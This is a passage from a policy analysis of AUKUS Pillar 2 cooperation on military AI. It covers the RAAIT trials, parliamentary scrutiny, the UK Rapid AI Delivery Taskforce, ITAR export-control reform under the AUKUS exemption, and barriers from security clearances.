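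Ministers and officials had defended Pillar 2 before the House of Commons Defence Committee in December. Jones said its purpose was "co-creation" rather than buying one another's equipment, and that the most advanced collaboration often happens out of sight. His underwater team had told him they would not have got as far without AUKUS. Pollard argued that Pillar 2 is harder to define than a submarine programme because its results may be components or code inside other systems.

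The MPs were not persuaded. Fred Thomas pointed out that Britain and Australia had bought different large underwater drones from different companies, and said it was "stretching the definition" to call it a success when the two could exchange information. He had noticed that the aim had shrunk from jointly developed equipment to compatible software.

For RAAIT, Jones's argument is stronger. The aim from the beginning was to exchange models across different drones, and three countries don't need to fly the same aircraft to benefit from that. But even if the software stays hidden, the ministry could report how many British units use a shared model, or how often it has updated one in service, without revealing how well the model finds tanks. Jones himself said he was concerned with getting capability to the forces and not with "endless science projects".

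Lovegrove blamed the slow progress on too many projects and too little money for each. He told the UK Parliament that a good Pillar 2 project should be advanced, useful to all three countries and open to contributions from each. All three should also be ready to commit serious resources to it, and ideally their forces should be able to use it soon. RAAIT does well on the first three criteria, but there is little public sign of committed resources or a date for use.

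Lovegrove and Pollard both said that choosing the main projects had to wait for an American review of AUKUS. That reasonably explains part of the delay, but not the missed 2024 target, because the US didn't begin the review until 2025.

The undersea project came a month after the committee's report. It gave the MPs one of the agreed programmes they had asked for, although ministers had accepted, well before the report appeared, Lovegrove's advice to pick a few signature projects. On 8 June, Dan Jarvis, answering for the Cabinet Office, promised "full steam ahead" with "pace, focus and significant investment", according to Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026). The House of Commons Defence Committee published the government's formal response on 9 July as its *1st Special Report* (2026).

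### Starting with a military problem

Outside analysts have reached similar conclusions about focus. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission* says that Pillar 2 was originally meant to deliver results quickly while the submarines took decades, but has made only incremental progress. In the centre's January 2026 paper, some officials favoured focusing on one project or mission. That would suit AI better than another list of technologies, because a recognition model is useful only as part of a larger task, such as a reconnaissance patrol.

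In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (Australian Strategic Policy Institute, December 2026), Bryce Barros proposes that the three partners begin with an operational problem they all share. They would first ask whether existing or planned equipment, different tactics or better links between their systems could solve it. Only the gaps that remained would justify new experiments.

Barros would judge Pillar 2 by how well a capability performs against agreed requirements, and by how long it takes to go from an agreed need to first fielding. The second measure is especially useful to outsiders because it requires only two dates, and publishing them would not help an enemy much. The governments have published neither date for RAAIT. Ministers set a target for putting the technology into programmes, but did not say which unit needed it or for what.

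Jones described an "inherent tension" in Pillar 2, because emerging technologies often begin as research without a settled use. A strict rule that the problem must come first might have prevented the early toolbox work, which was cheap and taught the partners a good deal. The rule makes more sense after a first successful trial, when each further demonstration costs more and adds less. RAAIT reached that point in 2023 or 2024.

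### The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the UK-US partnership

In June 2026 the British government set up another possible route, the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which has £100 million and reports to the Chief of the Defence Staff. According to the UK government's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*, it measures success in "operational advantage delivered, not technology demonstrated", which could be read as a criticism of RAAIT. Autonomous systems are among its four areas of work.

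The taskforce has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, so it could move faster than UKDI. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* lists processing intelligence and planning operations as early priorities, so drones may not come first. The taskforce's creation also places a second innovation body outside the NAD Group, a year after the ministry began gathering such bodies inside it. Companies can send ideas through an "Industry Front Door", but the taskforce warns that this is not a procurement process. Industry figures told Sifted that earlier initiatives of this kind had struggled to change the underlying incentives.

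The taskforce is also the British half of an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States, announced on 22 September 2026. Its American counterpart is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which took part in RAAIT. The Prime Minister's Office said the two would speed up delivery of "trusted, interoperable capabilities" and build on AUKUS. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) noted that the announcement included no spending commitment, list of projects or detailed timetable.

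Australia is not a member. Two governments can agree on standards more easily than three, and the AI toolbox began as a British-American project. But if Britain and the United States settle on common interfaces without Australia, Australian engineers may have to adapt their drones and models afterwards. The shared models could also lose Australian data, which was one of the reasons for the three countries to work together.

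Britain can also train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data under an agreement signed in August 2026, according to Cole and Wilkinson (2026) in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. Footage from a real war could improve a recognition model more than pictures of hired vehicles on a Wiltshire airfield. Britain would need Ukraine's permission to share the resulting models with its AUKUS partners.

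Cole and Wilkinson call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI. They also report worries in Westminster about an American "kill switch" and about dependence on an ally that some policymakers no longer trust. A model installed on a British computer would normally keep working if Washington ended its cooperation, but the updates would stop. British engineers would then need the data and the legal right to retrain the model themselves.

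## Export controls: what stood in the way and what the 2024 reform changed

The US State Department controls exports of military goods and know-how through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Under these rules, a British engineer with an American AI model on a Ministry of Defence computer may need the department's permission to give the model to a British drone maker. Since September 2024, an exemption for the AUKUS countries has removed the need for permission in most cases.

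### How ITAR works

ITAR applies to everything on the US Munitions List. The list covers hardware, technical data such as designs, instructions and software directly related to a military item, and "defence services", meaning help that Americans give foreigners with military equipment. A recognition model can come under ITAR in several ways at once, because the model is software, the notes on how to train it are technical data, and an American engineer who helps Dstl retrain it is providing a defence service.

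A model built to find tanks for a military drone is likely to be on the list, but a general-purpose image classifier sold to farmers and film studios probably isn't. The classifier would come under separate American rules for "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses.

Before the reform, an American exporter generally needed a licence or an approved agreement to send a listed item to Britain. The approval covered particular recipients and uses. If Dstl then wanted to pass the item to a British company or send it to Australia, it needed further approval from the State Department unless the first approval already covered the transfer. This was required because officials had vetted only the recipients covered by the first approval.

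### The case for reform

In *Breaking the barriers*, a 2023 report for the United States Studies Centre, William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute and Tom Corben complained that ITAR made little distinction between close allies and other countries, or between important and trivial items. Companies told them that the rules treated a commercial valve or a painted bracket like a missile guidance system.

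Greenwalt and Corben wrote that the many licences Britain and Australia needed could add up to months or years of delay, even though most approvals were formalities. One American contractor seeking a licence for materials needed in Ukraine ran into a dispute over a serial number, and an official told the contractor, "I don't care about the urgency; I have a process to comply with."

To comply, companies also had to pay for lawyers, trained staff and separate computer systems, which large arms manufacturers could afford but small firms often couldn't.

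The third complaint matters most for shared AI. Greenwalt and Corben described an "ITAR taint", meaning that once an American engineer has contributed even a small amount of controlled knowledge to a product, the United States keeps a say over where the product goes. Even a conversation over coffee could count. Some Australian companies therefore kept their best technology, including autonomous drones and software, away from American partners or made "ITAR-free" versions of it. The AUKUS trials are badly exposed to this problem because they depend on combining models and data from three countries.

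The State Department replied that British and Australian requests moved faster than any other country's, and American officials said the two allies eventually got what they asked for. Neither point addresses small companies that decide not to apply. But Greenwalt and Corben relied heavily on interviews, many of them with people who stood to gain from looser rules, so their report is better evidence of why firms stayed away than of how many did.

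### The case for keeping controls

The United States Studies Centre report also contains good evidence for controls. In October 2022, news reports revealed that Chinese military research organisations had acquired American software through resellers and front companies. One buyer had helped to design the hypersonic missile that China tested in 2021. The software was dual-use, so ITAR may not have covered it, but checks on onward transfer are meant to close this route.

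The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), the final rule on the AUKUS exemption, gives two further reasons. First, American expertise can strengthen a foreign force even if no technical data changes hands, so the department wants to know how foreigners use it. Second, a mistake is more serious when exporters decide for themselves that an item needs no licence, because an official can correct a mistake on a licence application before anything leaves the country.

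These are good reasons to check who receives a targeting model, but they don't explain why a bracket needs the same checks. Greenwalt and Corben accepted that controls were still necessary but wanted them concentrated on the items that mattered.

### The three reforms of 2024

Congress authorised an AUKUS exemption in December 2023, and each country then changed its own rules:

- **United States:** The State Department published the exemption in August 2024. It took effect on 1 September.
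- **United Kingdom:** On 16 August 2024 the government published an open general licence for the AUKUS nations, a standing permission that companies can use without applying for each export. It came into force on 1 September.
- **Australia:** The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 created exemptions for Britain and the United States. It also created new offences, which took effect on 1 March 2025.

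The dates of the British and Australian changes come from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026). John Healey, then defence secretary, forecast in Parliament that the reforms together would support up to £500 million of British defence exports a year, but he didn't say how much of that trade would have happened anyway (Healey, 2024).

Australia has tried to avoid creating a taint of its own. *AUKUS Export Control Reforms Need More Tweaking, Researchers Say* (Export Compliance Daily, 2024) reports that Australian officials intended their controls to lapse after "months, not decades".

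### The conditions of the AUKUS exemption

The wording in force in June 2026, in eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, sets five conditions for a transfer without a licence:

1. **Place.** The item must go to, or move within, the territory of Australia, the United Kingdom or the United States.
2. **People.** Every party must be eligible. National government departments and agencies are. American companies must have registered with the State Department, and British and Australian companies must be authorised users, which means that their own government and the US government have approved them.
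3. **Item.** It must not be on the Excluded Technologies List.
4. **Value and manufacture.** The transfer must stay below the amounts that require notice to Congress. It also must not involve making "significant military equipment" abroad, a category for the more sensitive hardware.
5. **Paperwork.** The sender must include the standard statement on where the item may go.

The exemption covers a transaction only if every party to it is eligible. Otherwise, the exporter has to find another legal route.

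The State Department amended the exemption on 30 December 2025 to make explicit that British and Australian government departments are eligible without appearing on the list of authorised users, which helps Dstl. It also added a second exemption for contractors who support the three countries' armed forces on site, including outside the three countries. This second exemption covers items "originally exported pursuant to a license or other approval", which does not clearly include items first exported from America under the main AUKUS exemption. A company engineer supporting British soldiers in Estonia might therefore be unable to use the second exemption for a model exported without a licence, even though they could use it for one exported under a licence.

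#### What the Excluded Technologies List means for AI

No entry on the list names artificial intelligence, machine learning or source code. Software is excluded because of the equipment it serves, as the full text in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* makes clear. The entries most likely to affect AI and autonomy are these:

| Subject | What is excluded | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|
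| Missile technology | Most items that the Munitions List marks as missile-related, with their technical data | Can include parts of long-range drones |
| Radar, electronic warfare and intelligence equipment | Certain classified items and classified data about them | Could include models that interpret signals |
| Underwater acoustic sensors | Certain detection systems and their technical data, even if unclassified | Could include algorithms for finding submarines |
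| Underwater drones | Design and manufacturing know-how for parts used only in classified payloads or to make the drone harder to detect | Could affect the new undersea project |
| Items with no other category | Everything, including software, unless the State Department has specifically approved it | Could catch a new kind of military AI |

The missile entry has an exception for flight-control systems that let drones operate as a swarm, which helps RAAIT. The State Department added it before the rule took effect, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Publishes AUKUS Rule Ahead of ‘License Free’ Defense Trade* (2024). A drone's ordinary camera and an unclassified model for recognising vehicles would probably fall outside the list too.

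The State Department checked three months of licence requests for Britain and Australia and found that the list would have excluded about 18% of them from the exemption. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, which is quick for military purchasing, but the teams at Upavon revised models during a single trial. Every request has equal weight in the 18% figure, so we can't tell from it whether the excluded ones were the advanced projects that Pillar 2 is for.

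Greenwalt said in 2024 that Pillar 2 would be "impossible to execute" under the reforms, except for purely military systems made by specialist military contractors, according to the United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS ITAR changes not much help for Pillar II tech*. This now looks too pessimistic, since the trials have continued and the undersea project has begun. Corben was milder a year later, saying in Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says* (2025) that matters had "improved somewhat" but that the three countries should exempt more items.

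On 30 May 2026 the AUKUS defence ministers promised to shorten the list. Squire Patton Boggs noted that the United States had published no amendment by 1 June. Britain and Australia keep their own lists, and the State Department expects that the three lists will never match perfectly because the underlying national laws differ. A company that both sends and receives models therefore has to check more than one list.

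### A hypothetical transfer

Suppose an American company builds a model that finds armoured vehicles in drone video. The model is on the Munitions List but is unclassified and not excluded. The company sends it to Dstl, where engineers retrain it on British images. Dstl then gives the retrained model to a British company, which installs it on a drone for the British Army.

| Step | Before September 2024 | Under the AUKUS exemption |
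|---|---|---|
| The American company sends the model to Dstl | Licence or approved agreement | No licence, if the company has registered |
| American engineers help Dstl to retrain it | Approved agreement, because their help is a defence service | No licence |
| Dstl gives the retrained model to the British company | US permission, unless the first approval covered the company | No permission, if the company is an authorised user |
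| The company delivers the drone to the Army | US permission, unless the first approval covered the Army | No permission, because the Army belongs to a national government department |
| The company sells the same drone to Poland | US permission | US permission |

The model almost certainly remains under American control after retraining on British images, because it starts from American weights. The State Department confirmed that military items made from technical data or services sent under the exemption remain subject to ITAR's rules on onward transfer. The exemption sets no amount of retraining after which a model counts as British. Greenwalt had recommended a minimum share of American content, below which control would pass to the country that did most of the work, in *Proposals for executive branch and congressional action to reform ITAR*.

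The arrangement could also fail if the model goes to a firm that is not an authorised user. If the British company hires a small firm to label new images and gives it the American model to speed up the job, the small firm has to be an authorised user too. The company could avoid this requirement by sending only the British images.

The exemption makes it easier to put a shared model on a British drone, but the company would still need US government approval to sell that drone to most of the world, including Poland. Samira Braund of ADS Group told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the chance to re-export a technology is a big part of an investor's return. A British company may therefore still prefer to train a model from scratch without American help, even if the American model is better.

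### Exchanges between governments

The first three AUKUS trials took place before the exemption came into force, so the partners must have shared controlled American items by some other route. One existing route was section 126.4 of ITAR, which lets US government agencies, and companies acting for them, make certain transfers without a licence. The three governments can also exchange technology under cooperative programmes with their own legal basis. The State Department says the AUKUS exemption covers only transfers that rely on ITAR for their authority, which keeps it separate from such programmes.

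The governments haven't said which route they used at Upavon, and a transfer from AFRL to Dstl would fit either. In 2023 Greenwalt recommended making full use of section 126.4 and setting up joint programmes for AI and autonomy, which suggests he thought more could be done under the existing rules.

The trials therefore can't show that government laboratories needed ITAR reform to exchange models. The exemption should make more difference when a laboratory gives a model to a company outside the original arrangement. The exemption also can't explain why RAAIT missed its 2024 target, though the old rules may have contributed in the first eight months of that year.

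### Who uses the exemption

Britain started slowly. In May 2025, Naval Technology reported that 98 British entities had approval and another 171 were seeking it. By October, Braund put the totals at roughly 250 for Britain and about 600 for Australia. In December, the State Department gave a combined figure of "over 700", which is hard to reconcile with Braund's combined total of about 850, though both sources used round numbers.

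Australia leads because its companies had worked with the United States under an earlier defence trade treaty since 2012, and its government looked for ways to carry those arrangements over. British firms had less experience. The number of American companies is not public, but according to Parallel Parliament, Maria Eagle, then the procurement minister, said it could be in the thousands because any company registered with the State Department qualifies.

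A company can join and never use the exemption, so these figures measure interest more than trade. The State Department did not give the number of transfers in its final rule.

Witnesses gave the House of Commons Defence Committee a mixed account in October 2025. Harry Holt of Babcock, a large defence company, said that all its businesses involved in AUKUS had joined and could now work "a little faster". Braund called the reform a "massive win" but described serious delays, with some applications taking four to six months. She thought the wait was now about one month. It isn't clear whether she meant applications to become an authorised user or for British export licences, since she had just mentioned both.

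Matthew Evans of techUK, which represents technology companies, said that many firms were reluctant to deal with anything connected with ITAR, and that the first applicants' experience had not helped. A month earlier, the MP Fred Thomas had relayed a harsher view from industry: "There may be an approved list, but we still cannot really do anything" (Export Compliance Daily, *AUKUS-ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears*). At the same hearing, Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, said that "ITAR-free" had become a selling point, particularly in Europe.

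The committee's April 2026 report called for more British companies, especially small ones, to use the reforms, according to Beyond the Vote. Publicity and faster approvals would help, but Evans also told MPs that Pillar 2 offered companies very little to bid for. A small firm with no prospect of an AUKUS contract may be right to spend its time on other work, and the ministry could probably get more of these firms to use the exemption by offering contracts than by explaining it again.

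### Security clearances and classification

The exemption governs whether an item may go to a particular organisation, but national security rules still determine which people there may see it and how they must store it. If Dstl sends a classified model to a British authorised user, the transfer may be lawful without an export licence, but an engineer at the company who lacks a security clearance still can't work on it.

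Sophia Gaston of King's College London told MPs that the lack of mutual recognition for clearances and classifications had "profoundly inhibited" the ITAR reforms. Companies ran into these barriers even when moving work between their own offices in the three countries. Each country has its own classification labels and handling rules, so a recipient may be allowed to have a document and still not know how to protect it.

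British clearance rules are a particular obstacle for small firms. Andrew Kinniburgh of Make UK Defence, a trade association, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that larger companies could no longer sponsor clearances for other organisations. A small firm now needs the ministry to sponsor it, which he called a "massive bottleneck". Many AUKUS discussions are classified, so a firm without cleared staff may not hear enough about a project to decide whether to bid.

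The three countries may not need identical classification systems. Steve Carlier of Rolls-Royce Submarines said that Britain and the United States had worked for years with two different systems by agreeing which levels were equivalent and how to handle the material. He expected to do the same with Australia. That approach worked in a long-established nuclear partnership with few companies, but it would be harder to repeat across the many technology firms that Pillar 2 is meant to attract.

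The committee asked the government to produce a plan within six months for the three countries to recognise each other's security clearances, or at least to let people keep their clearances when they move between the countries for AUKUS work. The engineering company Mott MacDonald had complained that experts could lose their British clearance while supporting a partner and have to reapply when they returned. When asked about progress in June, Jarvis (2026) reported none and left the matter to the government's full response.
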